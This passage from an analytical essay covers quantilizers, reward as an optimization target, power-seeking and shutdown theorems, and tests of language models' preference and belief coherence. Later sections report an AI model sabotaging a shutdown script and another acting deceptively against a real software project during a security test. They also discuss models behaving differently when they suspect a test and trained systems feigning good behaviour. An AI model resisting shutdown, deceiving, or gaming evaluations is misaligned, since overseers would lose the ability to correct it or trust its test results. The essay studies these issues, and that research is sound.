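At q = 1/3, the agent keeps its top two plans. Both are plans to stop if "off" is its favourite state, one is if "off" comes second, and neither is if "off" comes third or fourth. Averaged over these four possible ranks, the chance of continuing is (0 + 1/2 + 1 + 1)/4, or 62.5%. At q = 2/3, the chance falls below one half because the agent discards its two worst plans, which are more often plans to continue.

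This is consistent with Turner and Tadepalli, who prove that quantilizers favour larger sets of outcomes when the base distribution is even over outcomes. A base distribution that is even over plans gives "off" half of the probability, because three plans end there. If it instead gave each of the four final states a probability of 1/4, the quantilizer would continue 75% of the time at every value of q. The reduction in the table therefore comes from the base distribution, and mild optimisation alone would not produce it.

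Taylor's guarantee also depends on the base. A quantilizer never takes an action more than 1/q times as often as the base does:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

where D(a) is the probability of action a under the base and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer. Suppose actions can also have costs that the designers left out of the utility function. Each action contributes at most 1/q times as much to the quantilizer's average cost as to the base's, so the total is at most 1/q times as large. With q = 0.1, the expected cost is at most ten times that of imitating the base. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on unknown costs achieves a higher expected utility.

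If people would ignore a shutdown request one time in 1,000, a quantilizer trained to imitate them with q = 0.1 ignores it at most one time in 100. With q = 0.001, that limit rises to 100%, so the quantilizer might ignore every request.

The guarantee limits good surprises as much as bad ones. If people would come up with a brilliant plan one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 finds it at most one time in 100,000. To find it reliably, the designers would have to set q to about one in a million and accept up to a million times the expected harm of the base distribution.

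Ordinary quantilizers also do badly in repeated games, as MIRI notes. An agent that quantilizes each of ten successive choices with q = 0.5 can follow a particular sequence up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as often as the base distribution would. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs*, a later extension, adds an assumption about how costs arise and gives an algorithm for multi-step decisions that is not much harder to run than ordinary optimisation.

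Another objection to satisficers is that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since a maximiser would very likely meet the satisficer's threshold. A quantilizer has some protection against this, because people rarely hand their decisions over to a maximiser, so the base distribution should give building one a very low probability. That protection depends on the quality of the base distribution, which designers would have to learn from a limited record of human behaviour.

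Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee holds. The written reward may overstate an action's value by any amount, but there must be a limit to how far it can understate that value. If both errors can be unlimited, only pure imitation has a guarantee. Carey also assumes that people's own behaviour does reasonably well on whatever the reward leaves out. *when to use quantilization* defends a similar condition on the grounds that a teacher may forget to mention some failures, but shouldn't forget the ones they often commit themselves.

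Carey then tested quantilizers in three simple games with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, the agent controlled a hopping figure and was rewarded for leaning forward, though the real aim was to stay upright and travel. An ordinary reinforcement learner leaned forward and fell over. A quantilizer with q = 0.01, trained on human play, did much better than imitation. In a driving game and a pinball game, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, though they beat the reinforcement learner in all three games. Only pinball met the conditions for the guarantee, so the experiments give little evidence that the theory predicts where quantilizers work best. They suggest that quantilizers can avoid the worst results of a bad reward function, though this keeps them close to what people already do.

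### Is reward the goal?

Turner came to doubt that this work has much bearing on real systems. In 2023 he described his webcam argument, which extended the 2021 theorems, as correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that it treated reward functions as goals and real policies as optimal. He thought the follow-up work with Tadepalli handled reward more realistically.

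*Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that training an agent with reward does not necessarily make it seek reward. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press adjusts the robot's network to strengthen whatever it was doing at the time, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it, so the robot becomes more likely to do similar things in similar situations. If the robot later learns that the button causes these adjustments, it has no particular reason to press the button, because training never strengthened a desire to do so.

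Turner rejects the obvious objection that training, which selects for reward, should produce agents that want it. His counterexample is evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce people whose main aim is to spread their genes. Selecting for reward also selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If the agent receives reward exactly when it reaches a red object, training can't distinguish a desire for reward from a desire for red objects.

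Turner limits the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment. The argument is much weaker for systems that plan. The Go and chess program AlphaZero searches through possible continuations for the moves with the best predicted results, so critics reply that such a system does optimise its reward, or a learned estimate of it. Turner allows that some algorithms may produce reward optimisers, though he expects the main lessons to carry over to planning systems.

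The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised a different objection in a comment on Turner's essay. He argued that a system that understands its situation well will get more reward by choosing actions for their expected reward than by trying to complete the task, so training should come to favour choosing actions that way. For example, if graders accept a convincing wrong answer in 5% of cases, a policy that aims at their approval will collect rewards in those cases that a policy that aims at the truth would miss. Byrnes replied that an agent might come to want to complete the task first, and then avoid experiences that would change what it wants.

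Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, suggested that which side is likely to be right depends on when reward and task differ. If they differ only when the agent can seize control of the reward, an agent that wants to do the task can choose not to seize it. If they differ slightly all the time, as they do when people grade the work, the agent can't avoid the difference, and training keeps pushing it towards whatever the graders reward. Turner's argument is therefore more convincing about machines seizing control of their reward than about machines learning to please their graders.

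He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, because language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. Training could therefore strengthen thoughts about reward that a robot trained from scratch would not have. He still doesn't expect reward-seeking to arise spontaneously. He also distinguishes seeking reward itself from finding unintended ways to score well, such as writing the expected answers into a program to pass its tests.

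Even if Turner is right about reward, the case for expecting agents to seek power remains. An agent trained to succeed at tasks may come to want the results, and it would then have the same reasons to keep running as an agent that wanted reward. The rubbish robot would avoid the button partly to protect its current goals, a tendency Omohundro described, because pressing the button would change them. Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope pointed out that the robot might also want control of the button, to stop anyone from changing its goals.

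Training might even strengthen goals that lead to power-seeking. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a system with such goals would behave as its supervisors wanted as long as it expected them to penalise anything else. It would then earn high reward in training, which would reinforce the goals behind its good behaviour. The argument applies only to a system that already has long-range goals and understands that it is in training, and it includes no estimate of how likely either condition is.

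### Goals that training leaves open

To study which goals an agent might learn, Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, start from the "training-compatible goal set", which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, an agent earned a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Its training was consistent with two goals, getting the coin and reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

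Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new state, where one action leads to shutdown and the others lead elsewhere. Their result requires several assumptions:

- The agent has learned a goal, and every training-compatible goal is equally likely.
- There are finitely many states and actions, and no reward is negative.
- The agent is patient enough.
- Neither the shutdown state nor any state it can reach from the new one appeared in training.

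The shutdown state gives its reward once, while the agent can collect the reward of some other states repeatedly. If shutdown is optimal under some goal, its reward must be higher than that of any state the agent could revisit often enough, since otherwise revisiting that state would yield more total reward. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of such a state gives a goal under which the agent avoids shutdown. The swap does not affect the states in training, so the new goal is still training-compatible. If there are n such states, the rule is n-retargetable, and at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

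In the running example, the states a, b and c qualify when the discount factor is above 0.5, so at least 3/4 of the compatible goals favour continuing. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the actual share is about 95% at a discount factor of 0.5 and over 99.99% at 0.9. In the earlier version, where "off" gave its reward at every step, the shares were 62.5% and 72.5%. Most of the difference arises because shutdown now gives a single reward and nothing afterwards.

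The assumption about negative rewards therefore matters. If all the rewards ran from −1 to 0 instead, shutdown would end the losses, and an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would stop about 95% of the time. Martin, Everitt and Hutter found that AIXI's behaviour depends on the range of rewards in the same way.

The theorem would also not apply to an agent trained on shutdown. If the agent had already met the shutdown state in training, the compatible goals would have to fit its behaviour there, and designers could reward it for complying. This is only a partial answer, because shutting down in an unfamiliar situation might count as a different state for the agent's goal. Researchers could test whether agents that have practised shutting down in many settings still comply in new ones.

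The assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely is harder to defend. Thorstad's criticism of power-seeking theorems covers both this result and Turner and Tadepalli's, and his complaint about permuted goals applies to both. Krakovna and Kramar call the assumption a simplification and hope later work will relax it. Suppose training is ten times as likely to produce any particular goal that accepts shutdown as any particular goal that avoids it. If n = 3 and exactly three goals avoid shutdown for each one that accepts it, the probability of avoiding shutdown falls from 75% to about 23% (3/13). A tenfold bias the other way would raise it to about 97%.

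## Which model fits language-model agents

Whether training favours goals that accept shutdown depends on the system, and the most capable AI agents now run on large language models. Developers first train such a model to predict text, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. They don't give it a utility function, so researchers who want to know which formal agent it resembles have to infer this from its choices. Many have studied models' answers about what they would choose, because these are much easier to collect than choices with real consequences.

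### Fitting a utility function to answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, assembled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. A model could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers put each question in both orders, then fitted utilities that vary at random around an average. If outcome x has average utility μ(x) and spread σ(x), the chance that the model picks x over y is

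Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ turns a distance on the normal curve into a probability. With averages of 1 and 0 and spreads of 1, the model picks x about 76% of the time.

Larger models' answers fitted this formula better. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes, and the utility of a gamble was closer to the expected utility of its results. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

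This is good evidence that large models' answers are not random and are roughly transitive. It is weak evidence of completeness, because a model that must answer "A" or "B" has no way to report a gap. Suppose that, like Thornley's ice cream buyer, a model always picks mint chocolate chip over plain mint but picks at random between pistachio and either of them. The formula can reproduce this almost exactly by giving pistachio a very large spread. With averages of 1, 0 and 0.5 for mint chocolate chip, plain mint and pistachio, and spreads of 0.2, 0.2 and 10, it predicts that mint chocolate chip beats plain mint 99.98% of the time and pistachio 52% of the time. The formula would fail only if pistachio also came in better and worse versions.

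Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested coherence more severely by using better and worse versions of each statement. They took statements from the same collection and had a language model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, forming a seven-rung ladder. After several checks, they kept 100 ladders. They compared every rung with 30 other statements, 20 times each, and counted how often the share of wins never fell going up the ladder.

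Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of these comparisons passed, but the models picked the higher of two rungs about 97% of the time when shown both. In the failed cases, a model may have cyclic preferences like the pizza eater's, preferring an improved A to A, A to B, and B to the improved A.

| Share of comparisons that passed | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
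| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning, in which the model writes out its thoughts before it answers, helped every model in the table except GLM. Size predicted performance less well, since the full GPT-5.4 did worse than Mini whether reasoning was on or off. This is some evidence against the claim that coherence grows with scale, but developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the comparison less clear.

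The measure counts a single dip anywhere on the ladder as a failure, which makes models look worse than they are. If dips were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean a dip at only about 8% of steps. The measure can also make an agent look better than it is, since one that always answered "A" would win half its comparisons at every rung and get a perfect score. Opus 4.6 had the best score and also unusually flat curves. It can clearly tell the rungs apart, so its curves may be flat because a one-rung change seldom outweighs the difference between two unrelated statements. Either strong preferences or wide gaps would produce flat curves, but Ajayi and colleagues found that most choices were decisive, which points to strong preferences.

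### The axioms one at a time

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, wrote a separate test for each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms:

- **Completeness.** The model faces the same choice twice, with the options in a different order. It fails if its answer changes or if it calls the options incomparable.
- **Transitivity.** The model compares three options in pairs, and fails if its answers form a cycle.
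- **Continuity.** The model chooses between $20 for certain and a gamble between $30 and $10. As the chance of $30 rises from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, it should switch only once.
- **Independence.** A model that prefers $30 to $20 should also prefer a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases.

They found many violations, but consistently fewer in models that reason before answering. However, the prompts for continuity and independence included an instruction to maximise monetary gain. A model could pass both tests by doing the arithmetic, whatever it would have preferred without that instruction.

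Without that instruction, reasoning models still tended to maximise expected money. Qwen3-4B switched from the certain sum to the gamble almost exactly when the gamble's average payout exceeded the certain sum. It therefore resembled an agent whose utility equals its resources. Such an agent would gamble for power at even odds if winning would more than double its resources. If other models are similar, the caution that Forethought wants would have to come from deliberate training.

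Most of the models also strongly preferred an urn with known odds to one with unknown odds, as many people do in Ellsberg's example. This preference may violate independence, but the questions are not enough to show that it does, because red was always the winning colour. A model that assigned a low probability to drawing red from the unknown urn would give the same answers without violating independence. To rule that out, the researchers would have to offer the same bet on the other colour.

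Changing the mood in the prompt could override these preferences altogether. When prompted to act as a frightened person, Qwen3-4B almost never gambled, however good the odds. This behavior is inconsistent with a fixed utility function for money, but it is what we would expect from an agent whose main goal is to follow its instructions. The fitted preferences seem to belong to a model together with its prompt. Even the model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to its choice. In one published example, a Qwen model choosing between $20 and $30 reasoned that it should answer "Indifferent" because it cannot receive money, then chose the $30.

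### Beliefs that a bettor could exploit

An expected utility maximiser also needs coherent probabilities. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss, and probabilities are coherent if no Dutch book can be made at the odds they imply. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models how likely a share's return was to fall within various ranges, with each question in a separate session. They then calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked.

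In one case, a model assigned a probability of 40% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to one or the other. The first two figures should add up to the third, but they total 78.33%. A bettor who staked a dollar on each of the two narrow ranges and a dollar against the wide one would gain 3.34 cents whatever happened, or about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less, although the more coherent models tended to be more accurate. Irrelevant details in the prompt could raise the profit tenfold. Even relevant details, such as the company's name or a news headline, made the answers less coherent.

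According to economist Isaiah Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper showed in 2025 that a trader could exploit language models' incoherent probabilities with Dutch books and their cyclic preferences with money pumps. They also proposed fixing these inconsistencies by correcting a model's outputs after it produces them.

These are the losses that the coherence argument describes, but they do not show that models are under any pressure to avoid them. A model that answers in separate sessions has no record of what it has already turned down, so it cannot follow Thornley's rule for avoiding money pumps. The losses would fall on its users and developers, who can retrain it. Training for results may even correct the mistakes unintentionally. Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on forecasting outcomes made a model's forecasts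 more consistent, though consistency was not a target. That supports the view that selecting systems for success makes them more coherent, at least in their beliefs.

### One behaviour, many utility functions

Even if a model passed every test, its goals would remain largely undetermined. Andrews points out that, under the theorems behind these tests, choices satisfy the axioms if and only if some utility function, with suitable probabilities where needed, fits them. Passing therefore means that at least one function fits, and usually many do. Shah's construction, which fits a utility function to any policy, is the extreme case, but ordinary goals can be just as hard to tell apart.

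Suppose the operators in the running example tell an agent to issue command 1, and it keeps running and issues the command. It might want to reach the final state a, to issue command 1 for its own sake, to follow instructions, or to stay running regardless of which command it issues. These goals would lead to different behavior if the situation changed.

| What the agent wants | Another system will produce a if this one stops | The operators now ask it to stop | Command 1 produces a but then shuts the agent down |
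|---|---|---|---|
| State a | continues or stops | continues | command 1 |
| To issue command 1 itself | continues | continues | command 1 |
| To follow its latest instructions | continues | stops | command 1 |
| To stay running | continues | continues | command 2 or 3 |

No single column separates all four, and a questionnaire about final states would not include most of these variations.

A model's beliefs also make its choices ambiguous. Suppose a model says it has a 60% chance of completing a contract that pays $1 for success and costs $1 for failure, but turns it down. It may dislike losses at least one and a half times as much as it likes gains, or it may not believe the 60%. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities as well as its choice, then find the costs that best explain the choice. This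 works only if the stated probabilities guide the decision. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models' decisions on similar contracts were approximately rational given their stated chances of success. But Andrews reports that earlier work by Yamin and colleagues, on other decisions, found that stated beliefs did not fully explain what the models chose.

### Newcomb-like questions

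None of these tests separates causal from evidential agents, because nobody in them predicts or copies the model. DTBench, a test built at Redwood Research, includes cases where someone does. According to Epoch AI, it has 407 questions that have correct answers, such as questions about what a given theory recommends, and another 130 about which theory the model's own answers favour. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions.

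Newer models mostly favour taking one box. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that models current in early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, took one box in Newcomb's problem and chose to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. Of CDT, EDT and FDT, only FDT clearly recommends both answers.

This is not enough evidence to conclude that these models are FDT agents. The training data contain decades of argument about both problems, so a model can give the popular answer without using FDT anywhere else. Some attitude questions also measure other things. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* quotes one in which an AI assistant notices that a program will make an agent behave more as CDT recommends, and asks whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Claude Opus 4.7 said "No" all four times. The benchmark counts this as agreeing with CDT,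 but the answer could equally reflect a view about what assistants owe their users.

More capable models have tended to favor EDT more often on DTBench, but further training could reverse this. In the earlier game, two copies can each grab part of a shared resource. If training scores each answer against other answers from the same model, and 60% of those answers hold back, then holding back earns an average of 34 and grabbing earns 54. Training therefore reinforces grabbing, even though the copies get only 30 each when both grab and 50 each when both hold back. After researchers trained the open model Kimi K2.6 on similar games, it became more than three times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. A developer who relied on a model's evidential reasoning, for instance by rewarding predicted compliance, would have to check that this reasoning persisted after later training.

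### Power, patience and shutdown

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value things as means. They used 20 scenarios, each with two starting points that led to a good or a bad result with different probabilities. If the good result is worth 1 and the bad one 0, a starting point with a 70% chance of the good result should be worth 0.7. Larger models' utilities came closer to this pattern. The pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. This is some evidence of the means-end reasoning that instrumental convergence depends on.

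They then scored outcomes by how much power each would give an AI. Models of all sizes moderately favoured non-coercive power, while larger models, with some exceptions, strongly opposed coercive power. An agent with randomly drawn goals would have no reason to distinguish between the two. The pattern could mean that the models care about how they achieve their goals, or that they have learned what a good assistant is supposed to say.

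The models' answers about value change were closer to Omohundro's prediction. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models' answers were less accepting of such reversals, especially when the original preference was strong. Everitt's realistic agent would answer the same way. But the study did not change any model's values, and the researchers say their results do not show that present models resist such changes.

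The theorems about shutdown also depend on how patient the agent is. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and other sums up to five years later fitted a hyperbolic discount curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens, rather than a constant discount factor. An agent with such a curve may change its mind as time passes. For example, if it divides each sum by 1 + 0.1 × the number of months of delay, it prefers $1,000 now to $1,150 in two months, but prefers $1,150 in 14 months to $1,000 in 12. The questions did not test whether GPT-4o would reverse its choice in this way, because the $1,000 was always available immediately.

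Experiments in which a model can act are more informative about shutdown. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a script that would have shut it down before it finished a series of problems. It did this much less often when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. This suggests that much of the behaviour came from putting the assigned task first rather than from a desire to survive. But an agent whose goal is to finish its task can resist shutdown without valuing survival for its own sake, as Omohundro's chess robot does.

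In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute described a more serious case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. During a security test with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 acted harmfully and deceptively towards a real software project, although the institute says no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that its target was a real, unrelated person. Yet when asked separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful.

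A model that condemns an act when asked about it may still commit it in the middle of a task, which is the strongest reason to be careful with questionnaires. This also weakens Thorstad's appeal to the good moral sense that GPT-4o showed in conversation. The agent may be pursuing its assigned result and giving too little weight to harm, or it may be repeating methods its training rewarded without weighing the result at all. The conduct fits both explanations equally well, and neither requires a general preference for power.

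### When the model suspects a test

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have become safer or better at recognising tests. Suppose one kind of model always accepts shutdown, while another resists unless it recognises a test. If the second kind recognises 95% of tests, it has a 36% chance of passing 20 in a row, so 20 passes would favour the first kind by less than three to one. If the second kind recognised only half of tests, 20 passes would favour the first kind by about a million to one.

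A model can also look worse than it is if it suspects that a scenario is only a puzzle or a story, because it may then do things that it would not do to real people. The institute's finding about the real target counts against this explanation of Mythos 5's behavior, provided the model believed what it was told.

Evidence from a model's internal activity might eventually avoid the problem. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple classifiers to estimate an outcome's utility from this activity, and in larger models the estimates predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. But they trained the classifiers on the same questionnaire answers, so researchers would first have to show that the classifiers also predict what a model does when it does not suspect a test.
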